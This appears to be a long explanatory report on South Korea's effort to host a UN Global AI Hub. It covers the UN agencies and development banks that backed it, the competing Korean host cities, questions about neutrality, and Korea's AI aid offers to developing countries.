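UNICEF also buys from Korean companies. Since 2020 it has bought more than $900 million of their goods, including vaccines, Ji reported. One supplier, EuBiologics, has won contracts worth over 100 billion won. Korean companies that sell AI systems might hope for similar business through the hub. If they get it, UNICEF will need to be able to reject a Korean product that fails its tests, even though Korea is one of its main donors.

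Russell was also asking Korea for more help that week. She told Park that she wanted to extend the programme for children in crises and restore flexible humanitarian funding, which UNICEF can spend wherever the need is greatest. Several Korean lawmakers promised to argue for a larger aid budget, according to Ji. Her requests gave Russell good reason to praise the hub, so the conditions she attached are probably more informative than the praise.

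### Are the safeguards in writing?

The published accounts of the hub do not describe the protections for children that Russell asked for. Ji's article on her visit mentions legal and governance foundations, which cover part of Russell's first condition. It does not mention lasting funding or any specific rule on privacy, bias or misuse.

The declaration of May 21 was a chance to add such rules, since UNICEF was by then a partner. Digital Today's summary of the hub's plans includes setting technical standards and guidelines and promoting AI in developing countries. These standards could protect children, but they could equally cover only technical matters such as file formats. The summary does not mention children's rights, and the only arrangement it describes for working out the details is that working groups will draw up a plan in phases. Detailed privacy rules are more likely to appear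 in that plan or in UNICEF's host-country agreement than in a declaration.

At the UN General Assembly in autumn 2026, UNICEF joined other organisations in promoting a worldwide network for independent AI evaluation that puts children first, according to UNICEF's *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation* (2026). For the malnutrition system, independent evaluation would mean that someone other than its developers compared its scores with measurements of real children, including those who live far from a clinic.

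## Why did UNDP welcome the hub?

UNDP has staff in most developing countries who know what governments there need, and Korea was offering the engineers and computers to build AI tools for those governments. Korea was also a major UNDP donor already. Both were good reasons to welcome the hub, but it is unclear which mattered more to UNDP's administrator, Alexander De Croo.

It is also unclear how De Croo, a former prime minister of Belgium, responded when Kim met him on March 16, or which projects they discussed. Before the trip, New Kerala reported only that Kim would hold "consultations" about the hub at UNDP and his other two stops in New York.

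UNDP's later signing of the non-binding letter in Geneva on March 17, reported by Diplomacy Beyond, is better evidence. Six bodies signed that day, and UNDP was the only one of Kim's three New York hosts among them. Like the other signatories, it had probably decided before Kim arrived.

De Croo publicly supported the hub at the declaration ceremony on May 21. Digital Today reported that he and the heads of the ILO, the IOM and the ITU gave congratulatory remarks and promised to cooperate as fully as their organisations could. The article's English text mistranslates his name as that of Achim Steiner, a former administrator, but the Korean spelling beside it is De Croo's. The promise was general, and because the newspaper summarised all four leaders' remarks in one sentence, it is hard to tell what De Croo himself offered.

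### What UNDP could bring

UNDP works in about 170 countries and territories, often inside or alongside ministries. Breeze in Busan described UNDP's likely contribution to the hub as "public-sector capacity and development practice". For a ministry to use an AI tool, someone there has to want it, supply the records it needs, change how staff work and find money to maintain it after the trial ends. Engineers in Korea could do little of this, but a UNDP country office might do more.

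UNDP also runs the Seoul Policy Centre, which opened in 2011 and is based at Korea University. The centre helps other countries adapt Korean public policies. In 2025 it ran 24 partnerships with 23 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They covered governance and gender, the environment, private business and aid management.

El Salvador shows how the centre works. The country faces a growing risk of forest fires and lacks an integrated warning system. In May 2025, six Salvadoran officials visited Korea's forest service and learned about satellite monitoring, AI-based fire modelling and aerial firefighting. El Salvador's main coordinating body for forest fires then approved seven national priorities for an early warning system. The next phase is to design the system for protected areas and train 20 technicians. Twenty-six people from El Salvador and Ecuador also took part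 in an exchange on what they had learned from Korea.

This arrangement lacks a team to build and maintain the software, and the hub could supply one. That team could write one fire model for several countries and adjust it to each country's forests and weather. UNDP would still have to make sure a warning reached someone who had a fire crew and the authority to deploy it.

Most of the centre's other projects also concern administration more than AI. In Montenegro, the anti-corruption agency adapted a Korean method to assess 130 public institutions and produced 2,276 recommendations. In Kazakhstan, 162 rural entrepreneurs received training in online selling and market data. The centre does have some AI work, a set of tools called the Baro App Suite, but it is best at helping governments learn from each other.

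These figures mostly measure activity rather than results, since Montenegro could have ignored most of the 2,276 recommendations it received. The centre's best evidence of results comes from Argentina, where the province of Córdoba adopted a Korean-inspired system for monitoring its centres for survivors of gender-based violence. Waiting and response times fell by about 70 percent and user satisfaction doubled. The report says the monitoring system contributed to these gains, which is a reasonable claim because new staff or money could also have shortened the waits. Korea's foreign ministry paid for the report's production, so the centre was describing its results to a funder.

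### What UNDP could gain

The most obvious gain is the shared team of AI specialists, whom UNDP might not be able to hire alone.

Money probably mattered too. Donors tie most of the money they give UNDP to particular projects. In mid-2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expected official aid worldwide to fall by 9 to 17 percent that year. The forecast covers all aid, so it does not show how much UNDP itself lost in 2025 or 2026, but it explains why UNDP would want to stay close to a government still interested in funding development.

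UNDP also has urgent work unrelated to AI. De Croo began his June 10 speech to its executive board with his April visit to Syria (UNDP 2026). He told the board that four in five Syrians lived in poverty after 14 years of war. An administrator with such demands on his budget would find it much easier to support an AI centre if Korea paid for most of it.

Korea already had close ties with UNDP. UNDP (2025) called Korea one of its major donors and said Korea had sponsored its *Human Development Report*, a study of living conditions around the world, since 2019. The 2025 edition was about AI, and UNDP and Korea's foreign ministry held a joint launch in Korea. One of the Seoul centre's tasks is to channel Korean contributions into UNDP's wider work.

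In October 2025, five months before Kim Min-seok's trip, UNDP's acting administrator, Haoliang Xu, met South Korea's vice foreign minister, Kim Jina, in Korea. They discussed closer cooperation, including on humanitarian crises (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Kim Jina Meets with UNDP Acting Administrator*, 2025). Lee (2025) reported in *Vice Foreign Minister Kim meets with UNDP acting administrator* that the vice minister wanted a joint initiative called R.E.V.I.V.E. to produce "tangible results". De Croo therefore inherited a friendly donor that expected its funding to produce results.

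Private Korean support was also growing. UNDP (2026) announced that on April 14, 2026, four weeks after the Geneva signing, the Seoul centre and the Hyundai Motor Chung Mong-Koo Foundation agreed to support startups with social aims across Asia and the Pacific. In 2025, the centre ran an eight-week programme for 25 startups from 11 countries, backed by the Citi Foundation and the investment firm CVC Capital Partners. Both programmes could send the hub startups with products to test, though neither depends on it.

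None of this proves that UNDP signed because of the money. As a development organisation, it would have had reason to consider a shared AI centre even if a poorer country had proposed it. But UNDP signed a day after the meeting, and it might have taken longer with a poorer country.

### The hub UNDP already runs in Rome

UNDP and Italy's industry ministry already lead an AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome. They launched it in 2025 with the endorsement of the G7, a group of rich democracies that Italy had previously chaired. Through the hub, companies from G7 countries work with African ones on agriculture, education, language technology and data centres. The hub also has its own money to invest alongside partners in Africa, according to UNDP's *South Korea Governor of Chungcheongnam-do Province visits the AI Hub* (2026).

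The Rome hub is based on the view that private companies must be central, because governments, UNDP and traditional aid cannot spread AI on their own. African founders are expected to understand the local problem, while larger foreign partners supply tools and customers.

One example is NextAV, a Tunisian company that uses AI to sharpen free satellite images so that customers can monitor power lines, other infrastructure or the climate. Its model learns from pairs of blurred and sharp pictures, then estimates the missing detail in a new blurred one. NextAV joined the hub's Compute Accelerator, a programme to help African firms get processing power for AI. Terna, which runs Italy's electricity grid, is now testing whether the sharpened images are good enough for designing and monitoring infrastructure. The test is necessary because the estimated detail can be wrong but look convincing, such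 as a road that doesn't exist.

DeepLeaf, a Moroccan company, uses AI to assess crop health. It opened its underlying model to other African founders, who can adapt it to their own crops instead of building their own from scratch. UNDP calls this kind of reuse a "diffusion pathway" and says DeepLeaf's work now reaches millions of farmers with crop advice. DeepLeaf may have reached many of them without help from the hub, which is barely a year old, and that figure doesn't show whether the advice improved harvests.

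A third partner, the Italian cybersecurity centre Cyber 4.0, trains African startups to protect their systems from attack. This is useful for a company that will hold data on millions of farmers, and protecting the systems is cheaper before the company grows.

### Would a Korean hub duplicate Rome's?

The Rome hub mainly helps companies, most of them African, build products and find customers. The Korean hub would mainly serve UN organisations, which would develop tools together and use them in their own programmes worldwide. UNDP co-leads the Rome hub but would be one of at least nine UN bodies in the Korean one.

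The two hubs could still do much the same work. Suppose an African agriculture ministry wants to warn farmers about a disease of cassava, a root crop that many poor families eat. The Rome hub might help the ministry find a local company with a suitable model, and help that company get computing power and investment. UN staff at the Korean hub might build a free tool for several ministries to use. Both hubs would need thousands of photographs of diseased leaves, advice in local languages and officials who know how to respond to an outbreak. If they arranged all this separately, they would waste money and much of the ministry's time.

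Free tools from the Korean hub could also take customers from the African startups that the Rome hub is trying to build up. A ministry that gets a free cassava app from the UN has little reason to pay a startup for a similar one.

It would make sense for the Korean hub to concentrate on things that companies rarely provide, such as shared data, independent tests and software for public services, while the Rome hub supports the firms that build on them. The African firms could then use the Korean hub's leaf photographs, and a ministry could use its tests to find out whose app worked best. UNDP is well placed to arrange this because Keyzom Ngodup Massally, the director of the Rome hub, also heads UNDP's digital and AI programmes worldwide.

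The arrangement would become harder if the Korean hub also financed companies. In May, Finance Minister Koo proposed linking the hub to a development-bank centre that could fund AI projects in poorer countries. Korea also hopes the hub will create business for its own companies, as the Rome hub does for Italian ones. Italy and South Korea might then compete for the same African customers, with UNDP helping both.

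Neither UNDP nor Korea seems to have explained publicly how the two hubs would share the work. The nearest thing to an answer came when Park Soo-hyun, the governor of South Chungcheong, a province south of Seoul, visited Rome on August 27, 2026. The province had asked to learn how the Rome hub brings companies and governments together. Park said most Korean regions treated AI mainly as industrial development, while his wanted a balance between AI and people. He also hoped for a formal partnership with the Rome hub.

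UNDP described the Rome hub as "one reference point among several" for governments that want to work with companies on AI. This suggests UNDP is comfortable with more than one hub. But Park spoke for a province, and UNDP's account of the visit doesn't mention the national hub that De Croo had endorsed three months earlier. If the province signs its own agreement with Rome, Korea will have two separate AI partnerships with UNDP to coordinate.

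### De Croo's warning about readiness

In July 2026 De Croo went to Shanghai for China's World AI Conference as part of Guterres's delegation. He said the greatest risk was that AI would arrive before the institutions, skills, trust and safeguards needed to make it work for people, not that countries would fail to adopt it. "AI adoption is outpacing AI readiness to govern it well in most countries," he said, according to UNDP (2026).

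Suppose a welfare ministry buys an AI system to find fraud among 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The system catches 900 of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 99,000 honest claims, or 4,950 people. The seller can truthfully advertise that the system is about 95 percent accurate, yet roughly 85 percent of the people it flags are innocent. A ministry that isn't ready for AI might stop payments to everyone flagged. One that is ready would work out this problem before buying, have staff check each flagged claim and let people appeal.

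At a forum run by Tsinghua University, De Croo called for stronger national capacities across the Global South to put agreed principles into practice. If he is right, the hub should put much of its effort into training officials to test AI systems, write contracts for them and reject bad ones. The Seoul centre's anti-corruption work in Montenegro is closer to that kind of training than a new chatbot would be.

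The objection is that governments cannot put off using AI until they are ready. Civil servants can already use chatbots on their own phones, and a country that delays a good medical or farming tool loses its benefits in the meantime. UNDP seems to share some of this concern. Six weeks after De Croo's warning, Massally told the Korean visitors in Rome that AI could be "the great equaliser, if we choose diffusion", which means spreading it widely. The two positions are compatible if each new tool comes with the training and checks needed to govern it, but they conflict if a hub measures its success by how many tools it has released.

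De Croo also argued in Shanghai for smaller, "frugal" AI where it suits the task, to save energy and computing power. A model with 3 billion parameters, the numbers set in training, needs about 1.5 gigabytes of memory if engineers compress each parameter to four bits, so it can run on a good phone without an internet connection. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes at the same compression, so it needs several expensive chips in a data centre. The small model holds less information and makes more mistakes on hard questions, but it may be good enough to sort clinic forms or recognise a diseased leaf.

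This advice fits poorly with part of Korea's offer. Korea was promoting its computing infrastructure, but a rural clinic might need a small model that runs on a cheap laptop and makes little use of a Korean data centre. The hub could use Korea's large computers to train such models and give them away, but it would have to choose projects based on what clinics can maintain.

De Croo supported Korea, but in Shanghai he also met the city's mayor, Gong Zheng, and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, to discuss cooperation on AI for development. UNDP works with almost every government, and by the summer of 2026 it was discussing AI partnerships with Italy, Korea and China.

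## What happened to the hub after the New York meetings?

Within about two months of the New York meetings, nine UN bodies and five development banks had publicly backed the hub. By early December 2026, the hub had not opened, and the Korean government had not chosen a city for it.

### The Geneva letter

In Geneva, Kim met separately with the heads of the ILO (Gilbert Houngbo), the IOM (Amy Pope) and the WHO (Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus). South Korea's second vice minister of science, Ryu Je-myung, then signed the letter of intent with representatives of those three bodies, the ITU, the World Food Programme (WFP) and UNDP. Each representative could sign only for their own organisation, although Diplomacy Beyond described them as signing on behalf of the UN.

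Sources date the letter to either March 17 or March 18. March 17 is the right date for a ceremony in Geneva. Diplomacy Beyond gives that date, and the Yonhap report carried by KPL gives "Tuesday (local time)", which is the same day. The later date probably comes from the announcement, which Gokce (2026) reported in *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with 6 UN Agencies* that the prime minister's office made on Wednesday, March 18. Seoul was eight hours ahead of Geneva, so if the ceremony took place after 4 p.m. in Geneva, it was already Wednesday in Korea.

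Breeze in Busan wrote that the mix of signatories made the plan more credible. If a technical body such as the ITU had signed alone, the hub might have looked like a bid for prestige. The ILO, the WHO and the WFP had practical problems to bring to the hub, and the IOM works with data on people who cross borders.

On March 18 Kim spoke by phone for 20 minutes with the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, who had asked for the call. Kim asked Switzerland to take an interest in the hub. According to Kim's office, Parmelin said he hoped for closer ties with South Korea and more discussion of the hub. His reply was polite but committed Switzerland to nothing, and it was less enthusiastic than the word "innovative", which Korean officials attributed to him two months later.

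### From the letter to the May declaration

On March 24 Kim Woo-chang, the president's AI policy secretary, reported on the hub's progress to a government committee in Seoul. Asia Business Daily translated the committee's name as the "Global AI Hub Attraction Committee", so the government evidently still saw itself as trying to win the hub a week after the Geneva letter. Breeze in Busan described the committee as a step up from the earlier task force and a sign that ministries would now have to deal with budgets, laws and a location.

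By mid-year, the government had letters of intent with nine UN bodies, the original six plus UNICEF, the refugee agency UNHCR and the UN Environment Programme. On May 21, all nine issued a joint statement with Korea in Seoul. Five multilateral development banks also took part. Digital Today listed them as the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration.

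The heads of the ILO, the IOM, the ITU and UNDP attended the ceremony in person. A photograph printed with 전자신문's *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동* (2026) shows them with Kim and with deputies or other senior officials from UNHCR, UNICEF, UNEP and the WFP. The caption names nobody from the WHO, possibly because the WHO's yearly assembly usually meets in Geneva in late May.

The participants gave the hub three roles:

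- **Policy and standards:** helping developing countries adopt AI, and setting technical standards and guidelines.
- **Cooperation:** giving organisations and countries a way to share data, AI models and examples of their use.
- **Solutions:** building tools and models, and putting them to use in the real world.

The last two roles resemble the two-stage plan that Korean officials described, in which UN bodies would build a shared platform and then apply AI to their own work. Standards are a more ambitious addition. Few people would object to a common format for clinic records that lets a tool built for one country work in another. It would be much harder to agree on how accurate a medical AI system must be before a ministry may use it, because such a rule would shut some companies' products out of the market.

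Koo's plan would link the hub to a separate AI centre for the banks. UN bodies would find out what a country needed, then develop and test a model. If it worked, a bank could finance its wider use, which most UN bodies can't afford. For instance, it could lend a health ministry the money to take a tool from ten clinics to a thousand. The World Bank had already opened an AI and digital centre in Songdo in December 2025. The participants left the details of the plan to working groups.

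The ITU called the May 21 ceremony a launch. ITU's *Launch of the Global AI Hub* (2026) quotes its secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as saying that initiatives like the hub were "essential to ensuring AI serves everyone, everywhere". But Korean ministers were still promising in October that the hub would launch soon, so the ceremony is better understood as the launch of a plan for the hub than of the hub itself.

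### The contest among Korean cities

Kim was about to leave office as prime minister when the search for a site began. Han Seong-sook succeeded him on July 1, and her first official event was a meeting with ministers about AI, according to Newspim's *韓총리 "AI 전환 속도감 있게* (2026). She was still prime minister on September 9, when she addressed African ministers in Seoul, according to The Korea Herald's *PM calls for shared prosperity with Africa in era of AI transformation* (2026).

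The government had 500 million won (a few hundred thousand US dollars) for choosing the site, which would not cover the hub itself. 전자신문 reported that the money came from a supplementary budget the National Assembly passed in April, and that the science ministry and the National Information Society Agency were to lead the work.

At least three cities were campaigning to host the hub by November. Incheon, the port city west of Seoul that includes Songdo, emphasised its existing ties to the UN. Its mayor, Park Chan-dae, asked representatives of the 15 international organisations in Songdo for help, according to Asia Business Daily's *Incheon City Holds Meeting of International Organization Representatives* (2026). Park said it was rare for a city to have so many within walking distance of each other. The representatives promised to work more closely with the city, which fell short of backing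 its bid.

Incheon also offers its airport and port as places to test AI. On November 30, about 100 people, including city councillors, members of the National Assembly and university staff, adopted a joint declaration supporting the bid. Herald Business's *인천, 글로벌 AI 허브 유치전 본격화* (2026) reports that the city had made the hub one of its main policy goals and put a vice mayor in charge of a dedicated team.

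Busan, a large port in the south-east, made the most specific offer of office space. The city plans to have offices ready for immediate use in its Centum City district in 2027, and a dedicated base in a tower there by 2030. 권 (2026) reported in *'글로벌 AI 허브 유치하겠다' 부산시 AI 대전환 전략 발표* that the city signed a cooperation agreement on October 28 with partners including Pusan National University, Intel Korea, a financial group and the body that runs the UN cemetery for soldiers killed in the Korean War. Another partner was Royal Russell School, which is relevant because foreign staff will want to know where their children can study.

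Daejeon, a science city in the centre of the country, bid for the hub as a place for research. On November 16 it signed an agreement with 36 institutions, including KAIST and national institutes for electronics, energy and biotechnology. Herald Business's *허태정시장, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격 행보* (2026) reports that the mayor, Heo Tae-jeong, described Daejeon as a place to check whether AI solutions work. Its institutes would help develop policies and standards, and its universities would train people.

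Incheon would suit a hub that is mostly an office where UN staff meet governments and banks, because relevant organisations are already nearby, while Daejeon has the researchers for a hub that is mostly a laboratory. Breeze in Busan judged Songdo the strongest general candidate, although the outlet is based in a rival city. It suggested that Busan could take on specialised work such as port operations and disaster response, and warned against treating the hub as a prize for whichever region deserved one.

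Incheon expected the science ministry to invite bids in December, receive proposals in January 2027 and choose a site around February. This timetable comes from the city, not the ministry. *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범* (김, 2026) described the planned hub as a campus with resident staff from international organisations.

The government is also planning an Asia-Pacific AI hub, which grew out of the 2025 APEC summit. 박 (2026), in *글로벌 이어 '아태 AI 허브'까지…韓, 세계 AI 거점 속도낸다*, treated it as a separate project with its own budget and a proposed special district for AI. The two hubs' similar names make them easy to confuse, but progress on one does not mean the other has advanced.

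### How soon is "soon"?

On October 7 Ryu, who had signed the Geneva letter, told ambassadors from 22 countries that Korea would set up the hub. ZDNet Korea's *류제명 "한국, 국제기구·은행·산학계 잇는 '글로벌 AI 허브' 구축"* (2026) described it as a platform for cooperation that would go beyond a single international organisation, and said the government was still working to set up an office in Korea.

Twelve days later, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, went further and told officials from about 50 countries that the hub would launch soon. He spoke in Seoul at the first AI and digital summit the World Bank had held outside the United States. *배경훈 "글로벌AI 허브 곧 출범"...50개국 앞에서 국제협력 구상 제시* (박, 2026) does not give a launch date.

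The officials' 2027 target is still possible. If the ministry chooses a city in February, a small team could start work in temporary offices later that year, and the government could call that a launch. A full campus would probably take longer, since Busan's target for its permanent site is 2030.

The hub may also open before Korea's national AI computing centre, which Ryu said the country planned to finish in 2028. If the hub opened in 2027, it would need to get computing power elsewhere for at least the first few months, perhaps from Korean companies. It could still launch, since a team can build and test many useful tools without a national computing centre.

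### What the hub still needs

Korea's experience with the Green Climate Fund gives a rough idea of how much work is left. It took Korea several years to beat other countries' bids to host the fund and then negotiate a legal agreement with it.

| Step | Green Climate Fund | Global AI Hub by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founding decision | Governments agree to create the fund, December 2010 | Joint statement with nine UN bodies and five banks, May 2026 |
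| Choice of host | Board chooses Songdo, October 2012 | UN bodies back a hub in Korea, but the city is undecided |
| Headquarters agreement | Signed in June 2013, in force from August | Apparently none for the hub as a whole |
| Opening | Secretariat opens in Songdo, December 2013 | Officials aim for 2027 |
| First projects | Board approves them in November 2015 | Apparently none approved |

After the fund's board chose Songdo, Korea took about eight months to sign the headquarters agreement and another six to open the offices. At that pace, the hub would open around April 2028 if the decision came in February 2027. Korea could be faster this time because it has experience and can reuse parts of the old agreement.

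But the hub may be legally harder to set up than the Green Climate Fund, which had a single board that could choose a host and approve an agreement. If ZDNet Korea's description is right, the hub will not be a single organisation, so Korea may have to negotiate with each of the nine UN bodies, as it is already doing with UNICEF. Alternatively, the nine could let one of them run the hub and sign for the shared parts, or create a new legal body, which would probably be slowest.

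The UN bodies may also need permission from their own governing bodies. An agency head can often send a few people to a partner's office without asking member states, but the states that control the agency would expect a say in moving a whole department to Korea or committing part of the regular budget. Some of those states would rather have the staff in Geneva or in their own countries.

It is also unclear how much the final 2027 budget contains for the hub. Breeze in Busan pointed out that office space is only a small part of what a host pays for. A hub would also need administrators, lawyers, translators, information security and project money every year.

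The staffing talks with the UN were still going on in May, and recruitment may be difficult. Korean officials told Asia Business Daily that American and European staff of international organisations preferred to work in Western countries, which had counted against Korea's bid. Breeze in Busan listed visas, health care, schools and public services in English among the practical matters that would affect these staff. If few people agreed to move, the hub might have a mostly Korean staff, and the UN bodies would find it harder to treat it as their own.

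### Did Korea beat six richer offers?

Korean officials told Asia Business Daily in May that the United States, China, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India had also competed for the hub, and that other countries had offered "far more than Korea did". The officials said Korea won because it had a detailed plan for how UN bodies would use AI.

Breeze in Busan had reached a very different conclusion on March 28. It wrote that South Korea had "not yet secured a UN AI institution" and had no headquarters agreement, host city, operating budget or staffing plan. It also judged that Korea had attracted enough outside interest to justify serious preparation, and would now look bad if it failed to prepare.

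In the two months between the two accounts, three more UN bodies and five banks joined, and four heads of UN bodies travelled to Seoul to support the project publicly. They would hardly have done so if they were still considering Tokyo or Dubai for the same hub, so it is fair to say that Korea had become the host these organisations intended to work with.

The story of the six rivals is much less well supported. The officials gave no figures for any country's offer, including Korea's, and it is unclear who judged the contest. When Korea won the bid to host the Green Climate Fund, the other candidates were publicly known (Germany, Switzerland, Mexico, Namibia and Poland), and the fund's board made the decision. The AI hub had no equivalent board. Perhaps several governments made informal offers to individual UN agencies, and Korean officials later described these as bids in one competition.

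The American bid is especially puzzling. The same officials said the UN had been too distracted to plan for AI partly because the United States had suspended funding. The United States had also left the WHO in January 2026. It would be odd for a government that was cutting its payments to the UN to offer a large sum to host a new UN centre, though the offer might make sense if the president wanted American companies to run it.

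Switzerland is a more believable rival. It already hosts much of the UN's AI work in Geneva and could have lost some of it to Korea, and Parmelin asked for the call with Kim the day after the letter. But Switzerland may have been concerned about losing work without bidding for the hub, and Kim's office did not report that Parmelin made a competing offer.

China was interested in hosting an AI organisation. In June it was speeding up the creation of its own World AI Cooperation Organization, according to CRI's *중국, '세계AI협력기구(WAICO)' 설립에 박차* (2026). This does little to show whether China bid for the UN hub, because it could have wanted both or preferred its own body from the start.

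*유엔 글로벌 AI 허브, 대한민국이 설계하는 'AI 시대의 제네바'* (2026), a July column in the Korean newspaper 전자신문, still described the country as actively trying to attract the hub, six weeks after officials had explained how they won it. The UN bodies seem to have chosen Korea as a partner without yet committing to move there, so both descriptions were partly right.

Breeze in Busan also wrote that the result might be smaller than discussed, such as a training centre, a regional office or several sites with different roles. Nothing that happened between March and December rules that out.

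### Can an American ally be a neutral host?

South Korea has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, which keeps about 28,500 troops there. It is also a major producer of the memory chips that AI systems need, and Washington treats AI as part of its competition with China. Breeze in Busan argued that Korea therefore could not present itself as neutral the way Switzerland does, and that trying would weaken its case.

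Korea's answer, given by Cha Ji-ho's office, is that UN bodies can share data safely in Korea without depending on the United States or China. Korea has some grounds for this claim because it is developing its own large AI models, as Ryu told the ambassadors in October. The hub would therefore not have to send sensitive records to an American or Chinese chatbot.

The claim is still too strong, because Korea's AI industry depends heavily on American chips. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 of them to the Korean government and Korean companies. The United States controls exports of advanced chips and could attach conditions to future sales. If the hub rented servers in Korea from an American cloud company, a US court could still order the company to hand over data. The UN bodies could claim immunity, but they would be safer if a Korean company or the hub itself ran the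 servers.

However, the UN has never required its hosts to be neutral. Its headquarters are in New York, the Food and Agriculture Organization is in Rome, and the cultural agency UNESCO is in Paris. Italy and France are both American allies. The Green Climate Fund has been based in Songdo, South Korea, since 2013. Korea's UN ambassador was also chosen to co-chair the 2027 dialogue on AI governance, which is modest evidence that Korea's alliance with the United States does not disqualify it from a job that requires fairness.

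The practical danger is that a host can use its control over the border or the building for its own purposes. In 2025 the United States refused visas to President Mahmoud Abbas and other Palestinian officials who wanted to attend the General Assembly in New York, even though a headquarters agreement obliges it to let people reach the UN. A similar dispute could arise in Korea if, for example, Washington objected to Iranian engineers using the hub's computers.

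North Korea would be the hardest case. It is a UN member, and UNICEF, the WHO and the WFP have all run programmes there. South Korean law restricts contact with North Koreans, and UN sanctions restrict the technology countries may send there. If the hub built a tool for predicting food shortages, the WFP might want to use it in North Korea, where hunger is a serious problem. WFP staff would need to know beforehand whether the South Korean government could stop them.

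Breeze in Busan proposed that Korea meet a more modest standard than neutrality by showing that it can host the hub without letting any one power control it. It called for a hub open to many countries, with public legal terms, a clear international mandate and some distance from the promotion of Korean industry. Korea can do little about its alliance, but it can write most of these protections into the host-country agreement. Distance from industry promotion may be the hardest for Korea to accept, since several of its officials have promoted the hub as an opportunity for Korean companies.

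## Has Korea acted on its pledge to include the Global South?

Korea has partly acted on its pledge. Between March and early December 2026, it offered developing countries a loan, training, computing vouchers and places in new AI centres. Most of the new offers were for Africa. The largest was a $170 million loan to Tanzania for a technology institute that still did not exist in November. Several others were only letters of intent. None of this help came through the Global AI Hub, which had not yet opened.

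### What Korea promised

In New York, Korea pledged that cooperation through the hub would include the Global South, a loose term for developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. It is unclear how Kim worded the pledge or which of the three UN leaders heard it. He does not seem to have offered a sum of money, set a deadline or named any countries, so the pledge is easy to keep.

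Diplomacy Beyond's account of the letter that six UN bodies signed in Geneva the next day does not mention developing countries. The declaration of May 21 was more specific. Its slogan was "AI for all, AI to solve global challenges", and one of the hub's planned roles was to help developing countries adopt AI, Digital Today reported. It is fairer to judge Korea by that declaration than by what Kim said in March, but the declaration does not specify how much help Korea must give, so a small training course would satisfy it as well as a new data centre would.

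### How wide the gap is

Africa has less than 2 percent of the world's data centre capacity. Sidi Ould Tah, president of the African Development Bank, gave that figure at a conference of Korean and African ministers in Seoul in September, according to the bank's press release *KOAFEC 2026* (allAfrica, 2026). About 18 percent of the world's people live in Africa, so its capacity per person is at most a ninth of the world average. The gap in AI chips is probably wider, because many data centres only store files and run websites.

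Equatorial Guinea's deputy finance minister, Milagrosa Obono Angüe, told the conference that 80 percent of Africa's data was on servers abroad and that "Africa pays dearly for this". African companies and governments often pay foreign cloud providers in dollars, so their bills rise when the local currency falls. Foreign courts may also have power over the data.

Skills are harder to measure. In 2024 UNDP cited a survey by Zindi, a network of African data scientists, which found that only about 5 percent of Africa's AI specialists had the computing power they needed. If that is right, training more specialists won't help much unless they also get enough computing power.

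The African Development Bank estimates that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's yearly output by 2035, equal to nearly a third of its current economy. The bank wants to attract investors, and a gain that large depends on heavy spending on power, networks, computing and skills.

Countries can also lose from AI used elsewhere. At the May ceremony, the ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, warned that "unchecked AI divides risk becoming AI-driven inequalities" (ITU). For example, if companies in rich countries use AI to answer customers' calls, a poorer country may lose call-centre jobs whether or not it has any AI of its own.

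### What Korea has offered

| Offer | Money | Recipients | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank AI centre in Songdo, opened December 2025 | Grants, total unclear | Low- and middle-income countries | Open, and was hiring and inviting grant proposals in 2026 |
| Inter-American Development Bank AI hub, agreed October 2025 | $20 million in grants, plus $300 million in wider co-financing | Latin America and the Caribbean | No opening date when agreed |
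| Technology institute in Dodoma, August 2026 | $170 million loan | Tanzania | Not yet established in November |
| Korea-Africa AI hub, September 2026 | Unclear | African countries | Letter of intent |
| Cloud vouchers, September 2026 | Unclear | African start-ups | Announced |
| Joint hub for six development banks, October 2026 | Unclear | Developing countries in general | In planning |

The World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank projects predate the New York pledge, so Korea can't count them as keeping it. They are still useful evidence of how Korea helps.

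*Scaling Digital Impact Through Global AI and Digital Knowledge Center*, a presentation by World Bank economist Jieun Choi, described the Songdo centre as a way to turn Korea's digital experience into practical help for the Bank's projects. The centre planned to have eight staff, who could not do much on their own for more than a hundred countries, so its main value is probably its access to the Bank's lending. Its grants support work linked to current or planned Bank loans, and a country without a suitable Bank project would probably not qualify.

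The Inter-American Development Bank finances projects in Latin America and the Caribbean. Its president, Ilan Goldfajn, told The Korea Times (*IDB Group to set up AI hub in Seoul*) that the bank's AI hub would match Korean technology with the region's needs. Korea backed the plan with $20 million in new grants for technology and innovation. The $300 million from a joint facility with the Export-Import Bank of Korea is part of a wider package and could go largely to projects unrelated to AI.

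At the G7 summit in Evian, France, on June 16, President Lee spoke of the "utmost importance" of sharing the benefits of AI with all countries, according to *President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump* (Audouin, 2026). The session was about development cooperation at a time of falling aid. The presidents of the World Bank and the African Development Bank attended, as did leaders from Kenya, Egypt, India and Brazil. Lee's remark stated a principle but made no specific offer, though this was a good audience for one.

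Korea was more specific in September, when ministers and officials from 45 African countries came to Seoul. Koo Yun-cheol, then finance minister, presented a "K-AI Package" that combined data centres, energy, internet connections and AI for farming, health care and transport. He also announced cloud computing vouchers for African start-ups, which could presumably use them to rent processors over the internet instead of buying their own. It is unclear how much computing a voucher would cover, or whether the servers would be in Africa.

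On September 9 Koo and Ould Tah signed a letter of intent for a Korea-Africa AI hub. The two sides expect to put it in Korea, with money from Korean public and private institutions, and to review progress over the next two years, according to allAfrica's *Korea, African Development Bank Sign Deal to Launch Joint Ai Hub* (2026). The African Development Bank also signed a letter with KAIST for three years of work on AI skills and policy research (allAfrica), and another with Korea's National Information Society Agency (allAfrica, *African Development Bank and Korea's National Information Society Agency Deepen Partnership*, 2026). That agency is also helping to choose a site for the Global AI Hub, so the two projects share at least some staff work in Korea.

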